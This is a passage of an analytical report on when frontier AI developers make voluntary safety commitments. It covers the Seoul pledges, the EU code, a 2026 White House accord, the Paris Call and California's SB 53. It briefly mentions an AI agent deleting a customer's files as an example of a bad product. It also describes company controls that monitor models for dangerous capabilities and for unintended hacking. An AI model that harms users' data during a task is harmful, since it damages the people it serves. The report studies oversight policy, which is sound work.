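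The later signatures are weak evidence about whether frontier developers wait for one another, since most of the leading ones signed on the first day. Many of the eight companies that joined in September were in different businesses, such as Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell software, and NVIDIA, which makes chips. Apple signed just over a year after the first group, but it had announced its own AI features only about six weeks before signing, so it may have had little to commit to earlier. xAI, which Musk launched in the same month as the first signing, is not among the sixteen signatories.

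Each company wrote its own answer to the British request, so it was not a joint pledge. The government asked about nine areas of practice, ranging from model evaluations to the security of model weights. The companies named in the table met the firm deadline, but this was easy because they could just describe what they already did. Meta answered without having a framework at all.

### The EU code: signing in the last three weeks

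The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk.

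The European Commission published the final code 23 days before the duties began, so companies had little time to decide.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days before the duties began |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | The Commission publishes the code | 23 |
| 11 July | OpenAI says it will sign | 22 |
| 18 July | Meta says it will not sign | 15 |
| 21 July | Anthropic says it will sign | 12 |
| 30 July | Google says it will sign | 3 |
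| 31 July | xAI says it will sign the safety and security chapter | 2 |

Google announced its decision after two rivals had said yes and one had said no, and it expressed concern that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. It may have waited to see what the others did. But a large company might easily need 20 days for its lawyers to review a new legal text, so the date alone can't show which explanation is right.

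Meta refused to sign the code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It still had to find another way to comply with the act. A company therefore gains less by refusing to sign such a code than by refusing an ordinary pledge, where a holdout avoids the whole burden.

xAI's partial signature resembles the two-tier pact in the example. The company criticised other parts of the code, and under a single take-it-or-leave-it text it might have signed nothing. Dividing the code into chapters got its signature on safety without weakening that chapter for everyone else.

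### The White House accord and its late deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a single agreement with two names. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document's own title is Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

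- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The best evidence that signing together makes a difference comes from what Google and xAI did in September. By 12 September, the leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI had only endorsed Amodei's proposals. Seventeen days later, Google, xAI and Meta signed a promise of external assessment. Google and xAI may have changed their position because their rivals were signing too, because of pressure from a White House meeting, or both.

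The six companies also signed something weaker than what Anthropic had promised alone. The accord's third layer does not require employee-like access, and a much narrower audit could satisfy it. In the unanimity example, this would be like Anthropic offering something like an 8 and the six companies together agreeing to something closer to a 2. Anthropic kept its stronger promise after signing, so in its case the accord set a minimum and did not lower its commitment to the common level.

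The six companies and administration officials met again on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and agreed on dates for part of the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
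| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The December dates should matter most to Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. Anthropic already had METR's team inside the company, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements in November, though either might still need to hire an auditor with a broader task. There is no stated penalty for being late, and the wording on the board committee would let a company miss the date and still claim it had tried.

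Companies that sign a pledge without dates can add them later if they keep meeting. The accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards and best practices. According to Mint, Altman backed common limits on AI development in November and cited the companies' agreement in the accord to develop shared standards in support. But none of the other companies had promised to accept a limit.

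### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit. Governments, companies and civil-society groups signed it together. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the call remains open to others.

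By the next day the list had changed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, without giving a reason. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both add verification. The addition creates no specific duty, but it is odd for the versions to differ when the whole purpose of the pledge is a common text.

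The most concrete promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They make a much looser promise to support outside evaluation where proportionate to the risk and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep it without changing anything. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, but they set no date for either.

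Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. xAI and NVIDIA signed neither. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Call when Canada announced its support.

Google and Meta had accepted external assessment six weeks earlier, so that part of the Paris text probably didn't keep them from signing. The Paris signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which the quoted text of the accord does not require. Meta may have objected to that commitment, since it also refused to sign the EU code, but Google signed the code. Neither company's reason is known. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris text although the US government did not, so American companies were not simply following their government.

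Critics focused on enforcement. The French group CeSIA thought the call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to anything in the statement but said it would fail without regulators to follow up.

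### When the law requires a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law to require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice turns this into a duty to write a framework.

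| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission a year later |
| Must the developer publish its framework? | Yes | Yes | Not in full; signatories of the code show it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |

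These laws mainly fix two of the four dates that a commitment can have, the date the developer must publish and the date the terms take effect. California also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, review them every year, and publish any major change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer can still use an escape clause, but it must now do so publicly. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

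California's law doesn't set the capability thresholds or specify which safeguards a developer must apply when a model reaches one. A developer must publish a framework without waiting for its rivals, but it can still wait for them before promising anything demanding in it. The law may also give cautious lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises, because breaking one can now lead to a penalty.

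Most developers published their first frameworks well before the law required them to. METR's twelve companies had all done so by March 2025, about six months before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September and nine months before it took effect. He had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar requirement in September 2024, so no American law required a framework when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs. Expected legal requirements may still have influenced them, particularly the duties in Europe's AI Act, which were only months away.

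Developers released the versions written for California much later. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, and xAI updated its own two days before. The law produced the same last-minute timing as a pledge, among companies that had little new to decide.

SB 53 did less to reach the companies that had not yet published a framework. Its full duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the six Seoul signatories without a framework in December 2025 were probably too small at the time to meet both thresholds. METR found no additional company with a framework between March and December, which is what the war of attrition model predicts when a law is approaching. But the count would also have stayed the same if the remaining companies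 had never intended to publish a framework, or expected the law not to cover them.

The RAISE Act probably won't change many publication dates either, because California's law already covers most of the same developers. The act's shorter reporting period is the larger change.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or postpone it?

Wildeford argues that pledges help lawmakers by showing which practices work. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through industry associations before regulators made them compulsory, and he thinks AI could follow the same course. Writing rules too early also causes problems. His example is American environmental reviews, which were well intended but have delayed clean-energy projects for years.

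The pledges themselves often allow for later legislation. The companies intended the White House commitments of 2023 to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the accord of 2026 says it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time". The clearest case of a pledge becoming law is in California, which now requires the largest developers to publish the kind of framework that companies had promised at Seoul. Legislators could point to existing frameworks, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

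The federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. Three years after the first ones at the White House, it responded to a new series of AI incidents with another voluntary accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Some supporters see this as an advantage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard, though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

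This does not prove that the accord postponed a law, because the same administration might have opposed one anyway, leaving a choice between a pledge and nothing. The accord postponed a law only if one would have passed had the companies not signed. The model by Maxwell and colleagues shows how that could happen, since voluntary measures can make campaigning for stricter rules no longer worthwhile. But at least one signatory, Anthropic, kept promoting federal legislation after it signed, though its draft bill would have overridden some state laws.

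Even if pledges lead to law, they may do so too slowly. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary standards into regulation, while AI systems can go from guessing to outperforming people on a task within two or three years. More than 29 months passed between the first White House commitments and a California law taking effect. In the meantime, a company can abandon its pledge. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical situation.

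Olson wanted governments at the 2025 summit to make the Bletchley and Seoul promises compulsory and set a deadline for binding international laws. A deadline would have directly addressed the problem of speed, though governments can miss deadlines as easily as companies.

If all six companies meet the accord's deadlines and have auditors and board committees in place by the end of January 2027, supporters of a law can say that its requirements are practical, and opponents can say that the companies did not need one.

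## How do developers' differing incentives affect when they commit?

In most of the models described so far, developers are alike. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Anthropic from selling access to its AI models, so the same delay would affect them very differently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make a company more willing to develop AI carefully when its rivals might not. Each factor can be used to predict which developers will commit early.

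### Five factors and their predictions

Askell and colleagues start from four payoffs. A developer gets *a* if it and its rival both commit, *b* if it commits alone, *c* if it waits while its rival commits, and *d* if both wait. If the developer believes its rival will commit with probability *p*, committing is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

In the earlier assurance game, these payoffs were 2, −3, 1 and 0, and a developer had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would commit. The table shows how that threshold shifts when one payoff at a time changes by 1. The predictions in the last column are inferences from the factors.

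| Factor | Change to the example | How sure the developer must be | Who should commit early |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but p rises | 75% | A developer that can see what its rivals are doing |
| Shared upside | a rises from 2 to 3 | 60% | One whose customers and staff value a safer industry |
| Low exposure | b rises from −3 to −2 | 67% | One with other income or a long lead |
| Low advantage | c falls from 1 to 0 | 60% | One that would win few customers from a slower rival |
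| Shared downside | d falls from 0 to −1 | 67% | One that an accident or a strict law would hurt badly |

In a war of attrition, trust instead encourages waiting. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception for games in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a pessimistic simplification.

They expect cooperation to be hardest between close rivals, because each could take the lead if the other slowed down. To address this situation, OpenAI had promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

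### What each developer has at stake

The next table lists each developer's main incentives. The reasons in the last two columns are plausible inferences from each company's business, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

| Developer | Main business | Releases model weights? | Reason to commit early | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its models | No | Recruits and business customers who ask about safety | Its income depends on staying near the frontier |
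| OpenAI | Access to its models | A few | Similar customers, and public incidents to answer for | The same as Anthropic's |
| Google | Advertising | Smaller models | Other income to cover a delay | Less to gain from a reputation for safe models |
| Meta | Advertising | Many models | Other income, and heavy legal exposure | A threshold might prevent it from releasing weights |
| xAI | AI models, within Musk's group of companies | Some older models | Support from a larger group | It started late and had to catch up |
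| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing and other products | Some | Corporate customers who expect written policies | They also sell other developers' models, which have their own frameworks |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Many models | A framework for its own models costs it little | A slower industry might buy fewer chips |
| Chinese developers | Varies | Most of the best-known ones do | Government interest in safety | Being behind the frontier, and state rules that already apply |

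If distance from the frontier alone determined when developers commit, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been among the last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

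Yet Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks. One likely reason is that in 2023 a framework required little of them at first. Anthropic's models were then below the level that called for much stronger safeguards, so the most demanding promises would apply only later. Any developer with no dangerous model similarly loses little by committing, which weakens the common excuse for being late that such a developer has little to commit to.

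Developers with less to lose from a delay did not commit earlier either. Google and Meta could cover a delay from their advertising income, but both published their commitments after Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta by more than a year. The benefits of committing may have mattered more than the ability to absorb a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their models, so customers' doubts about safety threaten most of their income. Anthropic also says that its practices attract recruits. But Google sells models to businesses too, so these benefits only partly explain why it published later.

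Releasing weights gives a developer a stronger reason to wait. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or add filters that users can't remove. A threshold that requires such safeguards could therefore rule out open release for that model. In December 2025, METR listed six Seoul signatories without any framework, and all but Inflection had released open weights. But Meta and NVIDIA, which also release weights, had published frameworks, so releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from committing.

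### Shareholders and governments

A company that is about to sell shares has a reason to avoid expensive promises. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering, the largest on record, according to WPXI, and announced its training delay eleven days after trading began. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, pointed out that the October prospectus had described the same delay to investors as a risk, while Amodei's essay described it to the public as leadership on safety.

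Anthropic chose to delay before it listed, so the order of events doesn't show that the listing held it back. A better test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic will have public shareholders and must decide whether to extend the delay.

OpenAI instead put off a listing. Altman said it would be better off doing its safety work as a private company, according to Berkowitz. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he also said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved. Putting off a listing reduces business pressure but doesn't remove it, because a private company still has investors who expect a return.

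Governments can make developers more or less willing to commit. Anthropic lost federal business after a dispute with the administration, which may discourage other developers from becoming known for their views on safety. But officials and their allies can make waiting look bad. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their calls were just another attempt at regulatory capture.

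Developers might also say that they are waiting for a law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that limit agreements between competitors. In September, Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for either before addressing safety, ABC News reported.

### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the idea that developers need to act together. In a post on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can do so on its own. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he gave the example of Meta holding back its Muse model for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

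Zuckerberg gives two reasons for thinking AI labs can regulate themselves. He argues that users will not want AI agents that act against their instructions, so trust will become one of the main ways products differ, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He also supported independent evaluators and wanted a larger and more diverse group of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Later that month he told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (quoted in The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

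If he is right, safety is mostly a private good: the company that pays for it also gets the benefit. No developer would then have a reason to wait for its rivals, and none of the four models of waiting would apply. His view reasonably describes some safety work. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files is a bad product, and its developer will want to fix it whatever competitors do.

Askell and colleagues explained in 2019 why these incentives might be too weak. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward the safer one. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, such as victims of an attack that a model made easier. Liability helps, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

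In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about possible harm to young people from its social media platforms. Liability can therefore be very expensive, but the settlement came after the alleged harm. Paying after the harm is much less acceptable when the harm is a pandemic than when it comes from a social network.

Zuckerberg also described a commitment that Meta had made first. It would use the significant majority of its computing power to serve people rather than for what he called racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He invited other labs to do the same. A company with billions of users gives up little by making this promise, but a developer whose income depends on having the best model could lose a lot. Developers may often go first on the commitments that require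 the least sacrifice from them, so a company that is late on one commitment can be early on another.

### The cloud and chip suppliers

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a position close to Zuckerberg's. He called safety an engineering matter, not a legal one, and argued that people can control AI systems because people build them. In his view, this reduces the need for new regulation or a slowdown. He thought companies should release only products they are confident are safe, and that the market would hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

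Huang may well believe this, but his company, NVIDIA, also sells chips to nearly every developer that a slowdown would affect. Its incentives therefore depend on the commitment. NVIDIA gives up little by publishing a framework for its own models, as it did in early 2025. A promise to slow the whole industry could reduce its chip sales even if NVIDIA had nothing of its own to slow down.

Microsoft and Amazon have less reason to oppose a slowdown by one developer, because they can sell a rival's models to the same cloud customers. They also had less reason to hurry to publish a safety framework, because the most capable models they sold in 2023 and 2024 came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon both published at the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, as one would expect of large companies that regard a framework as a routine obligation.

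### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have made safety commitments, even though the Chinese signatories at Seoul lack frameworks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and 01.AI, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a domestic pledge that Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered strongly similar to international ones. Among other things, the companies promised to study the risks of AI agents and share their findings with the public.

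Zhipu and 01.AI signed both the domestic pledge and the Seoul commitments, but published no framework for the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a detailed framework for frontier risks. Other developers could have adapted it, so a lack of expertise in China does not convincingly explain why they did not comply.

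Regulation is a better explanation. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* points out that many Chinese safeguards are government requirements rather than voluntary promises. A company that already answers to a regulator may gain little by publishing a framework for foreign readers. DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety throughout development and advises users to require human approval for an agent's important actions.

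Chinese developers have also shown little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's first essay, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The distrust is mutual, as Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

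In terms of the five factors, Amodei's proposal had little shared upside for Chinese companies. He wanted developers to slow down, but he also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese model makers so that American companies would keep their lead. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called the proposal "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

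There is less disagreement about whether the danger exists. On the same day as the editorial, a Chinese standards body warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might develop faster than people could control. In December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong and the other speakers were researchers and advisers, so their views are only indirect evidence of what Chinese companies want.

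### Waiting for rivals or something simpler?

For each late developer, at least one explanation other than strategic delay fits the public record. The table compares them.

| Developer and commitment | Sign that it waited for rivals | Simpler explanation | Weakness of the simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, framework | It published within days of several other companies | A shared deadline, and doubt that such commitments are needed | Zuckerberg's statements come from 2026, so they may not reflect Meta's view in 2024 |
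| xAI, framework | None in its drafts | A young company with few specialists and weaker models | It kept the draft's threshold for dishonesty, so that part needed little work |
| Microsoft and Amazon, frameworks | They published at about the same time as Meta | A shared deadline, and reliance on other developers' models | Both had the staff to publish sooner |
| NVIDIA, Seoul commitments and framework | It signed after sixteen others had | It is mainly a chip maker | It had joined the White House commitments in 2023, so it already accepted some duties as a developer |
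| Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, frameworks | None had published by December 2025 | State rules, and models behind the frontier | By October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic |
| Google, outside evaluation | It promised this only when its rivals signed too | Pressure from the White House, and details still to settle | Anthropic had promised more without settling every detail |

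A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation only for the smaller companies. Having no model near a threshold is plausible for more companies, but less so as models improve. Zhipu is the clearest example. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A developer that releases a model in stages is already making the kind of decisions a framework is supposed to describe.

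Disagreement about the risk is harder to distinguish from waiting for rivals, because a company that thinks the danger is small would also feel no pressure to commit until most of its rivals had. After that, a company that was only waiting would probably commit willingly, while one that disagreed would promise as little as possible or nothing.

### Evidence that would separate them

Internal records could confirm that a company waited for its rivals if they showed that managers held back a finished framework until a competitor published. Embedded evaluators might see such records, but METR's team has employee-level access at Anthropic, which has usually gone first. The same access at Google or Meta would be more useful for this question.

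A commitment made soon after a rival's can also be evidence that the company was waiting, but only if nothing else explains the timing. Suppose that, without a deadline, a company waiting for its rivals would have a 60% chance of publishing its commitment in the month after they did, and a company ignoring them would have an 11% chance. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, publication in that month would raise the probability that the company was waiting from 50% to about 85%. If a shared deadline gave the company ignoring its rivals a 50% chance, that probability would rise only to about 55%.

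Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is the best example without a shared deadline, though OpenAI was also under other pressures at the time. Even if Amodei's essay caused the promise, that doesn't show that OpenAI had been waiting for Anthropic to act first.

The third kind of evidence is statements that name rivals as a reason, and the most direct example comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. By autumn it was delaying its next model without that condition. Anthropic could therefore have slowed down by at least some weeks on its own, which suggests that in June it was holding back because of its rivals. That fits the definition of strategic delay. The comparison is inexact, though, because a six-week delay to one model is a much smaller step than a general slowdown.

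OpenAI's statement of 30 November is weaker evidence. The company wrote that progress must not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", and it cited what it gave up by pausing in September as a reason for shared standards. This suggests that OpenAI might hesitate to pause alone again. But it had already paused without waiting, and it did not say that it was postponing any particular commitment until others acted.

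In its framework, Google DeepMind also reserves the right to hold back on some safeguards if other developers don't adopt them. Like Anthropic's pledge, this is a public statement that a company may wait for its rivals. None of these statements shows that a company had a safety framework ready and delayed publishing it to wait for rivals.

### How the record compares with the models

The war-of-attrition model fits the safety frameworks worst. It predicts that nobody follows the first developer to commit, but eleven companies did. It may better describe more burdensome commitments. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, no other large developer was reported to have matched it, but the record since then covers only a few days.

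The assurance game correctly predicts that developers would publish their frameworks in a cluster, but not that the cluster would come more than eight months after the three leading developers had all published. The joint promise at Seoul fits the model better than the frameworks' publication dates do. The companies that made the promise and then published nothing must have had different payoffs or never meant to keep it.

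The model of waiting to learn also predicts a surge, since the late developers had well over a year to watch how Anthropic's policy worked. A bad experience for the first developer would help distinguish the two models, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause could have been such a test. But METR's count of companies with frameworks had already stopped growing in March 2025, so a lack of new adopters after Anthropic's change would prove little.

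Varian's model of sequential giving predicts that the second developer to commit will do more than the first. OpenAI went second in committing to outside evaluators, but its terms were narrower than Anthropic's. One case can't refute the model, particularly because the model assumes that one developer's contribution can replace the other's, and OpenAI's evaluators can't replace Anthropic's.

The small number of companies limits all these comparisons. In October 2023, the British government asked Anthropic and five other large developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) for their safety policies. Two of those five published a framework before the Seoul signing. Suppose each had a 30% chance of doing so without Anthropic's example and a 50% chance with it. The probability that exactly two would publish is about 31% in both cases, so the result cannot show whether the example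 had any effect. The result is evidence against a much stronger effect, because if the example had given each company a 90% chance of publishing by then, the probability that only two would do so would have been less than 1%.

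## Are late commitments weaker than early ones?

A developer that commits late has had time to study its rivals' documents, so it could write a better one. But if it commits only because everyone else has, it has reason to promise as little as possible. Models of waiting differ on whether late commitments are weaker. In Varian's model, the second contributor makes up for the first one's low offer, while developers that wait to learn from their rivals may leave out whatever proved burdensome.

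In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) expected late joiners to do less, based on research into how practices spread. In one study they cite, the first adopters of civil service reform wanted its practical benefits, while later ones adopted it because others had. Another found that hospitals that adopted a quality management method early wanted efficiency, while later adopters wanted legitimacy.

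### What the White House signatories disclosed

In 2023, two groups of AI companies signed nearly the same White House commitments 53 days apart, so early and late signers can be compared. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether its bug bounties cover its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The scoring used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

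| Signed | Companies | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 37% to 83% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 37% to 53% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | – |

The September mean is 44.6% using the paper's chart, which lists the software company Palantir at 47% and the data company Scale AI at 40%. The text lists both at 37%, which would lower the mean to 42.9%. The July group's mean is well above either figure.

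The July group's extra 53 days can hardly explain a gap of 24 points, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. The wording of the commitments doesn't explain it either, because the September signatories made a broader promise but disclosed less about keeping it. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

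Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Six of the group's seven companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Its low score suggests that signing early did not in itself lead to better conduct, though this is only one company.

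The scoring also suits some businesses better than others. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, while companies that develop few models of their own could lose points for not describing how they protect model weights. Forum membership itself earned most of the points on the indicator on sharing information about risks, but leaving that indicator out narrows the gap by less than two points.

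### Twelve frameworks, scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the texts of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and each area carries equal weight. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

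The table lists the companies in the order they first published. Cohere's exact date is unknown, so its place after Microsoft and Amazon is an assumption.

| Order of publication | Developer | Overall score | Rank by score | Best area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 34% | 1 | Governance, 49% |
| 2 | OpenAI | 33% | 2 | Treatment, 38% |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 20% | 5 | Treatment, 27% |
| 4 | NAVER | 10% | 11 | Governance, 18% |
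| 5 | Magic | 11% | 10 | Analysis, 14% |
| 6 | Meta | 21% | 4 | Analysis, 27% |
| 7 | G42 | 24% | 3 | Governance, 38% |
| 8 | xAI | 16% | 8= | Identification, 22% |
| 9= | Microsoft | 18% | 6= | Treatment, 28% |
| 9= | Amazon | 18% | 6= | Treatment, 23% |
| 11 | Cohere | 8% | 12 | Treatment, 12% |
| 12 | NVIDIA | 16% | 8= | Governance, 23% |

The median company scores 18%. Scores are low partly because the criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop, and Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational. But they calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices would earn 75% and the median company scores 20%.

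If late developers had mainly used the extra time to learn, their scores should be closer to that 54%. A company could have reached 34% by copying Anthropic's text, yet none of the seven that first published in 2025 scored above 24%. G42, which scored highest of the seven, had help from SaferAI, which carried out the assessment. The assessment used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which came out after most of the seven had published, so those companies could have copied it only when revising their own. But xAI finished its framework three months after that version came out and scored 16%.

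Some later developers improved on earlier work in places. Meta and xAI scored highest on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta described specific threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

### Do scores follow the order of publication?

The five companies that published before 2025 scored 22% on average, and the seven that published in 2025 scored 17%. A rank correlation, which uses the full order, is 1 if every earlier publisher outscored every later one, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if publication order and score are unrelated.

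The rank correlation is calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Anthropic and OpenAI add nothing to the sum because their ranks match. NAVER was fourth to publish but eleventh by score, so it adds 7², or 49. The sum for the twelve companies is 129.5, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 129.5 / (12 × 143), or about 0.55. Correcting for tied ranks lowers it to 0.54.

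This suggests that earlier frameworks tend to score higher, but twelve cases are too few to establish it. If the rankings by date and by score were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly zero to 0.85. The result also depends on which companies are included.

| Companies included | Rank correlation |
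|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.54 |
| All twelve, treating the six from February 2025 as tied | 0.40 |
| Without NAVER and Magic | 0.88 |
| Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.03 |

The pattern looks almost perfect without NAVER and Magic, two early publishers with low scores, but it disappears without the three leading developers. Dating xAI's framework from its final text instead of its draft makes almost no difference.

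Including the six signatories that had published nothing by December 2025, and ranking them last on both measures, would raise the correlation to 0.86. But it would rise only because a company without a framework is automatically both late and without a score.

### Late joiners in older voluntary programmes

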